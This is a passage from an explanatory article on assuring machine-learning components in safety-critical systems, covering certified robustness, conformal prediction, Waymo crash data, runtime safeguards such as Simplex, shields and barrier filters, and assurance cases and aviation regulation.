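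For example, if σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28 and R = 0.64. The formula works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. For any network, a change of distance d can't reduce the leading label's probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). This bound is 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64, where the runner-up could become equally likely.

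More noise doesn't always increase R. Doubling σ to 1 would double R if the probabilities stayed the same, but noisier images are harder to recognise. If pA fell to 0.7 and pB rose to 0.3, R would shrink to 0.52.

Nobody knows pA exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, pA is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the radius only to about 4.4σ. Because the limit is estimated from samples, the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and in service that classifier has to run the network many times per image.

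Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. No exact verifier comes close to this on networks as large as theirs. But a distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a typical ImageNet photograph, changes each by only a third of one brightness step.

The certificate for a particular photograph doesn't depend on how common such photographs are, so it stays valid if operating conditions change, but it may no longer be useful. Brightening the image by adding 0.01 to each of its 150,528 numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a distance of 3.9, far outside the certified radius. The 49% figure comes from one set of test photographs, and the share may be very different for a fleet that encounters other scenes.

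### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a network's single answer into a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and engineers have 99 new examples with known distances. They sort the network's errors on these examples from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 4 metres, they report every future estimate as plus or minus 4 metres. The true distance will be within that range at least 90% of the time.

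With n examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method assumes that the n old examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. With 99 old examples and a miss rate of 10%, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds however large or badly trained the network is, although a bad network will have a wide range.

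The guarantee is an average over possible sets of 99 examples. For any one set, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. A smaller miss rate also requires proportionally more examples, as it does in failure-free testing. The rule needs at least 999 examples for a miss rate of one in 1,000, and almost a billion for one in a billion.

The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If the fleet starts to drive more at night, the old and new examples are no longer exchangeable, and coverage can fall well below 90%. Exchangeability also fails when examples come from neighbouring frames of a video, which resemble each other, so 99 frames from one drive provide much less evidence than 99 separate drives. And if engineers make the car brake earlier because of the new ranges, it will meet different situations, which the old examples may no longer represent.

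Verification tools now use conformal prediction when a network is too large for proof. A simple version draws random inputs from the permitted set, runs the network on them and puts a box around the outputs. It then draws a second batch, measures how far each output falls outside the box, and enlarges the box using the same rule as for the distance errors. If the enlarged box contains only acceptable outputs, the network's output on a new random input will meet the specification with at least the chosen probability. The number of undecided ReLU units doesn't matter, because the method only runs the network.

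According to Ladner and colleagues, two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and its Python successor n2v, offer this kind of analysis. The NNV team says this analysis scales better to larger networks and inputs than the tool's exact methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees. *NNV3* (2026) describes the latest version, in which any feature built for the sound mode also works in the probabilistic mode, including support for video and for networks that process graphs.

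A probabilistic result can't replace a proof of local robustness. It covers inputs drawn at random from the permitted set, while an attacker would choose the worst one. In the earlier example of a unit with 1.8 million inputs, a deliberately chosen change can have over a thousand times the effect of a random one. A tool could therefore correctly report that 99.9% of changes are harmless even though a harmful one exists.

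The competition doesn't separate sampling results from proofs very well. SobolBox only samples inputs, so when it reports that a property holds, its author calls the result "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 the organisers credited SobolBox with 204 such results, in the same column as the other tools' proofs.

### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo's taxis have produced some of the best evidence from actual operation. By June 2026 they had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its count includes crashes regardless of who was at fault.

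People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Crashes in which an airbag went off were 82% less frequent than with human drivers, with no correction. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. A count of 3 could plausibly occur by chance if the expected number were 8, but not if it were 58. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

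The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found a large reduction. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). But the two analyses disagree about individual cities. The last column comes from ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

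| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction (Waymo) | Reduction in crashes (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in one analysis and the smallest in the other. The analyses count different crashes over different mileages, so their results needn't match. Waymo's crash rate varies fairly little between these cities, while the human rate varies more than threefold, so the percentages depend heavily on how researchers calculate the human rate. In its calculation, Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which is reasonable because dense areas have more crashes. A national average would be a worse benchmark. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) reprints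 a company analysis in which drivers in Memphis were involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than human drivers would have had. The evidence covers the whole service, including the remote staff who advise cars in difficulty, so it can't show how reliable any one learned component is.

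On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 six days earlier. In a separate incident, one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. In *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told KQED that "recurring incursions" into active construction zones made the freeway service an imminent hazard.

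The 82% figure and the ban are compatible. Waymo compares crash rates only on surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Its analysis also counts only crashes, so a car that drives past workers in a closed lane without hitting anyone has no effect on the result.

Even an analysis that included freeways could miss the problem. Suppose a fleet meets one closure in every 100,000 miles, wrongly enters 1% of them, and injures someone in one of every 20 entries. Over 271 million miles, it would enter about 27 closures and cause one or two injury crashes. At Waymo's rate, there would be about 180 injury crashes over that distance, so one or two more would be too few to notice, even though the risk to road workers might be unacceptable.

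The software also changes, and Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo combines the data from all versions because splitting it would leave too little for each, and it points out that recent miles make up a growing share. Combining the data is a sensible way to measure the service's overall effect, but it can't show that a particular update fixed a particular fault.

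Waymo had already tried to fix this problem. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents and began to restore them on 29 July, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones and other hazards. The relevant measure is closures passed rather than miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 passes without an entry, all with the software it plans to use. The passes would also have to cover many different closures, because a thousand passes of the same closure provide little more evidence than one.

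## Can the rest of the system make an unverified component safe?

Updating a learned component usually requires new tests and proofs. Engineers can avoid much of this work if another part of the system can override the component when its commands become dangerous. The safety argument then depends mainly on that part, which can be simple enough to prove correct.

### The Simplex architecture

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, ending the dive less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this case because engineers can protect a neural network in the same way that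 Auto GCAS protected the unconscious pilot.

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a simple backup controller can keep it safe, and a switch chooses between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity".

Suppose the machine starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. At each step, the switch predicts where the learned controller's command would lead. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the switch lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over, which works because the machine is still in a state the backup can handle. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the machine stays safe indefinitely.

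This argument requires a proof that the backup works and that the switch predicts correctly. It doesn't depend on how the learned controller chooses its commands, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having some confidence in the main controller, because the safeguard is meant to add to that confidence.

Sometimes even the backup doesn't need to be proven safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021), the backup generates a complete plan and a checker tests whether the plan is safe. If the next plan fails the check, the machine follows the last one that passed. This arrangement provably prevented collisions in simulated groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

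### When the switch must act

A car travels at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup system brakes at 6 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.1 seconds. The car covers 30 × 0.1 = 3 metres during the delay and 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 metres while braking, so it needs 78 metres to stop.

A switch that waits until the gap is 78 metres may act too late, because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it has to ask whether the gap will still be long enough after one more step:

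- At 82 metres, holding the speed leaves 79 metres, and the car needs 78, so the switch allows it.
- At 82 metres, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared also leaves about 79 metres, but the car would then be faster and need 79.5, so the switch brakes.
- At 80 metres, even holding the speed leaves only 77 metres, so the switch brakes and the car stops 2 metres short of the obstacle.

A simple formula gives the required distance for a car on a straight road, but not for an aircraft above mountains. Auto GCAS therefore repeatedly simulates the aircraft's recovery manoeuvre and compares the predicted path with a map of the terrain.

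### Shields

A shield is a safeguard that a program generates from a specification. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) generates shields for learning agents from specifications in temporal logic, a notation for statements about events over time, such as "never enter the lava" and "after an alarm, the valve stays shut until someone resets it".

The program also needs a simplified model with a finite number of states. It marks the unsafe states, then marks every state where all available actions might lead to a marked one, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to mark. The shield permits only actions that are certain to avoid the marked states, and every unmarked state has at least one. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better.

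If outcomes are random, the agent may have no action that is certain to be safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) therefore computes the risk of each action, meaning the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield forbids actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. If that would forbid every action, the shield permits only the least risky one.

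Pranger and Könighofer tested this on a grid where an agent had to reach a goal without slipping into lava. On slippery tiles, the agent had a 10% chance of sliding sideways. They trained agents without a shield and with shields set to thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, five times each. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal fairly well but kept falling in throughout training.

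The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't limit the total risk. An agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one accident. At 0.1% the chance is still about 10%.

The model can also become too large. Pranger and Könighofer's tool stores every state individually, which restricts it to small problems. Ten cars with 100 possible positions each have 10²⁰ combined states.

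### Barrier-function filters

Machines that move continuously need a different kind of filter. It uses a barrier function like those described earlier, but with the sign reversed, so that h(x) is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe set. If the learned controller proposes the command u_L, the filter finds the command u that

minimises |u − u_L|²  subject to  ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α·h(x).

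Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. If the proposed command meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

For example, suppose h is a robot hand's distance from a wall and α is 2 per second. The hand may approach at up to 0.6 metres per second from 30 centimetres away, but at only 0.1 metres per second from 5 centimetres away. If the learned controller commands 0.4 metres per second towards the wall and 0.3 sideways, the filter changes nothing at 30 centimetres. At 5 centimetres, it cuts the approach speed to 0.1 and leaves the sideways speed at 0.3, whereas a Simplex switch would replace the whole command.

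### Filtering a learned robot policy

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (2025) added a barrier-function filter to such a model. The filter identifies the most dangerous obstacle, models an ellipsoid around it and keeps the robot's hand outside that ellipsoid.

*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it holds. A program computes h by solving Poisson's equation on a map of occupied space from depth sensors. The solution is zero on every obstacle and positive in the space between them, like the temperature in an evenly heated room whose surfaces stay at zero. The filter applies the safety condition to hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. On a real robot, the filter ran 150 times a second, while the learned policy produced new plans 10 times a second.

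In simulation, Wilkinson and colleagues tested the policy π0.5 on 1,600 attempts at household-style tasks with obstacles in the way.

| Method | Completed the task | Avoided collisions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 49.1% | 23.1% | 18.3% |
| With VLSA | 68.1% | 73.0% | 54.4% |
| With VLPSA, held object ignored | 52.2% | 76.7% | 38.0% |
| With VLPSA | 55.5% | 91.2% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA, but VLSA completed more tasks. VLSA had one advantage in the comparison, because it received the identity of the relevant obstacle from the simulator.

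The effect on performance depends on the task. With VLPSA, overall success rose because fewer attempts failed because of collisions, but on tasks that varied the object to pick up, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%. Sometimes the filter pushed the robot off its path, and the policy then tried to grasp an object that the filter blocked it from touching. The filter considers only the next movement, so it can't plan a way round.

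The mathematics assumes that the map includes every obstacle, so the 8.8% of attempts that still ended in a collision don't contradict it. Some collisions happened because an obstacle never came into view, some because a held object slipped in the gripper, and others because of a quirk in the simulator's contact physics.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

These filters can't check a perception network, because it doesn't output actions and the system has no correct answer to compare its output with when it receives a new image. Engineers can instead monitor whether the image resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the system can ignore the network's output or hand control to a backup.

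*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a network that locates runways for landing aircraft. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the stated operating conditions. The second rejects an image if its brightness, saturation, edges or overall variety of pixel values are extreme compared with the training images. The third compares the network's internal values with those it produced when it answered correctly in training.

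The network failed to meet a strict standard for locating the runway in 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The rates below follow from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
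| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

The monitor for unfamiliar images rejected 20% of the wrong answers and 19% of the correct ones, so it did hardly better than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. Even with all three monitors, the answers that got through were wrong almost as often as before.

The same monitor reacted strongly when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time and the monitor rejected every image. But with light fog, the monitor missed 63% of the errors and rejected 41% of the correct answers. The network can get unfamiliar images right, and it also makes mistakes on familiar ones. Dario and colleagues deliberately chose a simple monitor, so better ones are possible, but they conclude that current monitors reject too many correct answers for safety-critical use.

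Published results often give only the false-alarm rate at a setting that catches 95% of anomalies. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) explains that a useless detector scores about 95% on this measure. Even with a score of 5%, a detector checking ten camera images a second would still raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

Monitors that follow a whole task can do better. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) monitors the internal values of a robot policy and keeps adjusting its alarm threshold during use. In simulation, it raised false alarms on 8.2–8.9% of successful attempts, but on 19–37% when several conditions changed at once. On one set of tasks, it flagged 94% of failing attempts by the time they ended. That figure fell to 29% when the threshold was adjusted using failures as well as successes, presumably because the monitor came to treat failure as normal.

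An alarm can still come too late for a backup to help. On another set of tasks, only 48% of failing attempts triggered an alarm in less time than the fastest successful attempt took to finish.

Zheng and colleagues propose using thresholds measured in tests to decide when a safeguard should intervene, but warn that these thresholds are not formal guarantees. A monitor can make the system switch to its backup earlier, but the proof still depends on a switch that acts in time without the monitor.

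### When the system misjudges its state

The braking car needs 78 metres to stop. If its sensor reads 80 metres when the true gap is 75, the switch brakes too late and the car hits the obstacle at 6 metres per second. If the reading is right but a wet road limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, the car hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second. And if a camera network fails to report the obstacle at all, the switch treats the road as empty and never brakes.

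Engineers can allow for the first two errors if they know their maximum size. A sensor error of at most 5 metres adds 5 metres to the required gap. Conformal prediction can supply such a limit from test data, but the safety result then depends on a statistical guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) presents a monitor that checks whether a learned barrier function still meets its conditions, and limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole run. The monitor could warn that a model no longer fits the machine, but engineers would still need to provide a safe response to the warning.

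A missed obstacle is a much harder problem. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) trains a network to imitate a filter that has full information about the scene. The new filter needs only an ordinary camera and no estimate of the robot's or obstacles' positions. It reduced collisions in simulation and in real tests, but it is itself a learned component, so the same safety question applies to it. Simplex works best when the unverified component only proposes actions and the switch gets its information from another source, such as radar.

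### When there is no safe fallback

A car can usually stop as a fallback, although stopping in a fast lane may cause a crash. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight. Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace for aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. Fallbacks can also conflict, for example if an aircraft must climb to avoid the ground while another aircraft is directly above. One solution is a combined safeguard that considers only manoeuvres that avoid both collisions, but this costs more to develop than two separate safeguards.

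Engineers can also check in advance that a safe action will always exist. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for shields that work with continuous states and can remember earlier events. Such a proof covers only the situations in the model. If a person steps out 20 metres ahead of the car, it cannot stop in time and can only brake to reduce the impact.

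### When interventions cause harm

A switch that returns control as soon as the danger passes can alternate between full braking and acceleration several times a second, which wears out parts and alarms passengers. Engineers can make the backup keep control until the machine meets a separate release condition, as Auto GCAS does. However, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the backup in the traditional design never gives control back, so the system loses the benefit of the better controller after one intervention. They add a rule for returning control and retrain the network on the situations in which it failed.

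False alarms can also make people disable the protection. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off. The designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From these tests, they decided that the system should not act until 1.5 seconds or less remained to start a recovery.

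Late intervention is possible with learned controllers too. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) reports that the architecture's switch overrode a neural network in a simulated local power grid only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. The grid stayed safe even when an attacker altered the neural network's inputs.

### Harms that are hard to write down

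All these safeguards need someone to define what is unsafe. This is easy for a collision but much harder for a spill, because the danger depends on how a bag's contents shift as a robot lifts it. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter for such cases that is learned from a network's internal representation of the scene. It also shows why abrupt switching works poorly, because one earlier type of filter prevented the spill but stopped the robot from lifting the bag. Wilkinson and colleagues object that learned filters are only as reliable as the models behind them.

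Other filters enforce rules based on what objects are as well as their shape, according to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026). For instance, a rule against carrying a full cup over a laptop becomes an ordinary geometric limit once the system has recognised both objects, but the system again relies on a learned component to recognise them.

The same difficulty arises with the Waymo cars that entered a closed construction zone. They hit nobody, so a filter that only prevents collisions could have let them through. Engineers could add closed lanes to the unsafe set, but the filter would then work only when the car recognised the closure.

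## How do engineers argue that a learned component is safe enough to approve?

Proofs, test results and safeguards each support only part of the claim that a system is safe. An assurance case combines them in a written argument that a regulator can check. NCC Group (2026), a British security company, uses a car's annual test certificate as an example. The certificate is evidence for the claim that the car is roadworthy. But an examiner inspected the car in April 2025, so anyone who relies on the certificate the following March also assumes that nothing important has broken since.

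Engineers often draw the safety argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, reasoning, evidence and assumptions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a pipe-following underwater vehicle whose engineers used the notation to break its mission into smaller goals.

### A case for an engine bearing

Suppose a network reads recent sensor data and estimates how many flight hours an engine bearing has left. The airline lets the aircraft take off only if the estimate is above 100 hours. An underestimate wastes money, but an overestimate could let the bearing fail in flight. Part of the assurance case might look like this:

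- Claim: the bearing will not fail in flight.
- Argument: the network never overestimates by more than 60 hours, so a bearing with an estimate above 100 hours has more than 40 hours left, which is longer than any flight.
- Evidence: test results and proofs about the network.
- Assumptions: the sensors work, the engine runs in conditions like those in the data, and the airline follows the 100-hour rule.

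For formal evidence, the engineers could prove the three kinds of property in Collins Aerospace's competition benchmark, which covers networks like this one. Ladner and colleagues give the sizes of the changes for robustness and monotonicity. For the bearing, these proofs would show the following:

| Property | What a proof would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Changing 2 to 16 inputs by 5–40% barely moves the estimate for one recorded case | Whether that estimate was right |
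| Monotonicity | Signs of wear that are 5–20% stronger don't raise the estimate for one recorded case | Larger changes and other cases |
| Output range | The estimate stays within an expected range for certain inputs | Whether the range is right, and all other inputs |

None of these properties limits the overestimate to 60 hours. If a bearing has 120 hours left and the network outputs 300, a verifier might correctly prove that no permitted change moves the output by more than 20 hours, but the estimate would still be at least 160 hours too high. A network that always output 300 would be perfectly robust, and its estimate would never rise with wear. Engineers could detect this fault with a range property, but only for inputs where they already know roughly what the output should be.

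The 60-hour limit therefore depends mainly on tests. If engineers run 300 bearings to failure and the network never overestimates by more than 60 hours, they can say with 95% confidence that it would exceed that limit for fewer than 1% of similar bearings. This is much weaker than showing that it never would, and probably not good enough if a failed bearing could endanger the aircraft. A second safeguard, such as a detector for metal particles in the oil, could support the claim better than more proofs about the network.

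The sensor data may also miss some kinds of damage. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) proposes a more transparent type of model, for which a solver could prove similar properties, although nobody has yet run a solver on it. The paper points out that a property of the estimated damage doesn't cover failures that the model doesn't register, and that airlines may currently use such health monitoring to adjust only maintenance tasks that don't affect safety. The claim about the bearing goes well beyond that, as would telling pilots about the health of parts during flight, another use that Kaulen and colleagues mention.

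### AMLAS

In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a safety case. In each of its six stages, engineers fill in a template to produce part of the argument.

In the scoping stage, engineers start from the dangers of the whole system and work out what the network has to do to prevent them. For the bearing, this gives the 60-hour limit on overestimates, which depends on the rest of the system. If the airline lowered its threshold from 100 hours to 70 and kept the same margin, the network could overestimate by only 30 hours.

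In the requirements stage, engineers translate this limit into something they can measure on a trained network. AMLAS separates performance, such as the size and frequency of errors, from robustness, meaning the conditions in which the network must perform that well. Engineers must also justify how they translated the limit. A limit on the average error would be a bad choice here, because a network with an average error of 20 hours could still give an estimate that is 200 hours too high for one bearing in 50.

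In the data stage, engineers argue that their data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. This is hard for bearings because airlines usually replace them before they fail, so nobody finds out how long most of them would have lasted. Engineers can run bearings to failure on a test rig, which gives accurate lifetimes, but a rig may not reproduce the conditions in a real engine. AMLAS also requires a separate set of verification data that the people training the network can't see.

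In the learning stage, engineers train the network, record the reasons for their design choices and test the network on data reserved for this purpose. If it falls short, they return to an earlier stage. In the verification stage, they test it on the unseen data and use formal proofs where possible. This is the stage at which they check Collins's three kinds of property.

In the deployment stage, engineers put the network into the real system. They check whether earlier assumptions hold, such as the expected amount of sensor noise, and decide how the system will detect and tolerate wrong estimates.

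AMLAS covers components that engineers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It describes what evidence to collect but not how much is enough, so two competent teams could follow it and reach different decisions about the same network.

### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, applies to any kind of system and sets stricter rules for the reasoning. Each step should be deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true. "The network was accurate in tests" doesn't imply "the network will be accurate in service", so engineers have to add the missing claim that the tested bearings resemble those in the fleet, and then support it.

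Engineers must also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or a step might be wrong. One defeater for the bearing might be that none of the engines in the data flew in sandy air. The engineers can refute this by testing bearings from desert routes, or they can narrow the claim to exclude those routes. If the risk is small enough, they can accept the doubt, but they have to record it and explain why they accepted it. They aim for a case so thorough that no realistic new information would change the decision.

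Assurance 2.0 also assesses how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose someone is 50% sure that a network is accurate enough. If it passes a test that accurate networks pass 99% of the time and inaccurate ones pass 90% of the time, their confidence should rise only to 52%. If inaccurate networks passed just 5% of the time, it should rise to 95%. A robustness proof is closer to the first test, since an inaccurate network can easily be robust.

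AMLAS and defeaters work well together because AMLAS lists the evidence that a learned component needs, and reviewers can use defeaters to challenge each item on the list.

### The rules in late 2026

Aviation regulators sort functions into five levels by the worst effect of a failure. Failure of a level A function could destroy the aircraft, failure at level C could noticeably reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, and failure at level D has only minor effects. Most documents written specifically for AI are still drafts or voluntary.

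| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition SC-AI-01 (2022) | Final; binding on a project once EASA applies it | Machine learning systems within the scope of EASA's guidance |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 (2024) | Published guidance | Systems that assist or work with people; not levels A or B at first |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | Draft | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
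| EASA's proposed AI specifications | Draft | General standards for systems that assist or work with people |
| FAA roadmap (2024) | Published strategy, not binding | Case by case, starting with less critical functions |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Level C and below |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Published, voluntary | AI in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Published, voluntary | Automated vehicles |

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, adds extra requirements called special conditions when existing rules don't cover a new technology. One of these, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), requires an applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in the agency's guidance. Guidance that isn't binding in general can therefore become binding for a particular aircraft or piece of equipment.

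*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers from three aerospace companies, gives examples of what these objectives involve. Applicants must quantify how well the network will perform on new data. If they change the hardware or software that runs the network, they must work out which evidence still holds. This is sensible because rounding can differ between machines. At first, EASA will accept only networks trained offline on labelled examples.

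EASA published its proposed specifications in November 2025, partly to bring the requirements of the EU's AI Act into aviation. Public comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation. Comments on the new concept paper closed on 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

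The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent set of rules. Under its roadmap, companies propose specific uses and agree with the agency on how to show that each one is safe. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The first approvals will cover only learned AI.

Both regulators are helping to write ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the industry standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. If the FAA and EASA endorse it, companies could use one process for both, as they already do with DO-178C for ordinary software. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, gave a target publication date of June 2026, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft. A companion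 report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing car safety standards to AI and includes guidance on building an assurance argument. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full ISO standard. UL 4600 requires an independently assessed safety case for the whole vehicle and lists many topics that the case must address. Neither has a ceiling like level C in the aviation draft. The binding decisions come from vehicle law and operating permits, such as Waymo's in California.

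### What formal methods contribute to approval

None of these documents requires a formal proof about a network for approval, but proofs can count as evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace tested this in ForMuLA, a project that reported in April 2023. They applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The methods helped to check whether the network was stable, robust and behaved as intended, all of which correspond to objectives in EASA's guidance. EASA and Collins also concluded that the tools needed to scale better.

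A regulator also has to decide whether to trust the verifier. In a paper on AI for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently checks its output. DO-178C follows a similar principle for conventional tools. This principle should favour verifiers that write out their proofs, because a company could then concentrate on getting the small proof checker approved instead of the whole verifier.

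### What regulators have approved

The clearest case in aviation is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has approved a method for showing that this network complies with the rules for several types of equipment. That is an important step, but it is not approval to install a finished product.

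The function is also deliberately undemanding, since it is at level D and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA did not relax its requirements just because the network was one part of a larger piece of software.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to grant its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. EASA's paper for September 2026 lists the agency's guidance and research but no approved product.

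*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, an FAA report, also sketches an argument for a much more critical function. It uses three "overarching properties" instead of a fixed list of development steps. Roughly, the engineers must define the right behaviour, show that the system has it, and show that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. The last is especially difficult for a network, because nobody can tell which weights are extra. The approach needs further work, according to the report, which is not an approval of the system.

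Medicine has gone further. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the sale of IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it. The FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and only with one model of camera. A trial of this size was useful because an error rate of around one in ten was acceptable.

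### Do assurance cases encourage people to see what they want?

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the case had missed serious dangers and that the people preparing it had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after decades of flying. Nancy Leveson of MIT argued in 2011 that this is a general risk, because people who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence. She recommended that they try to show it is unsafe.

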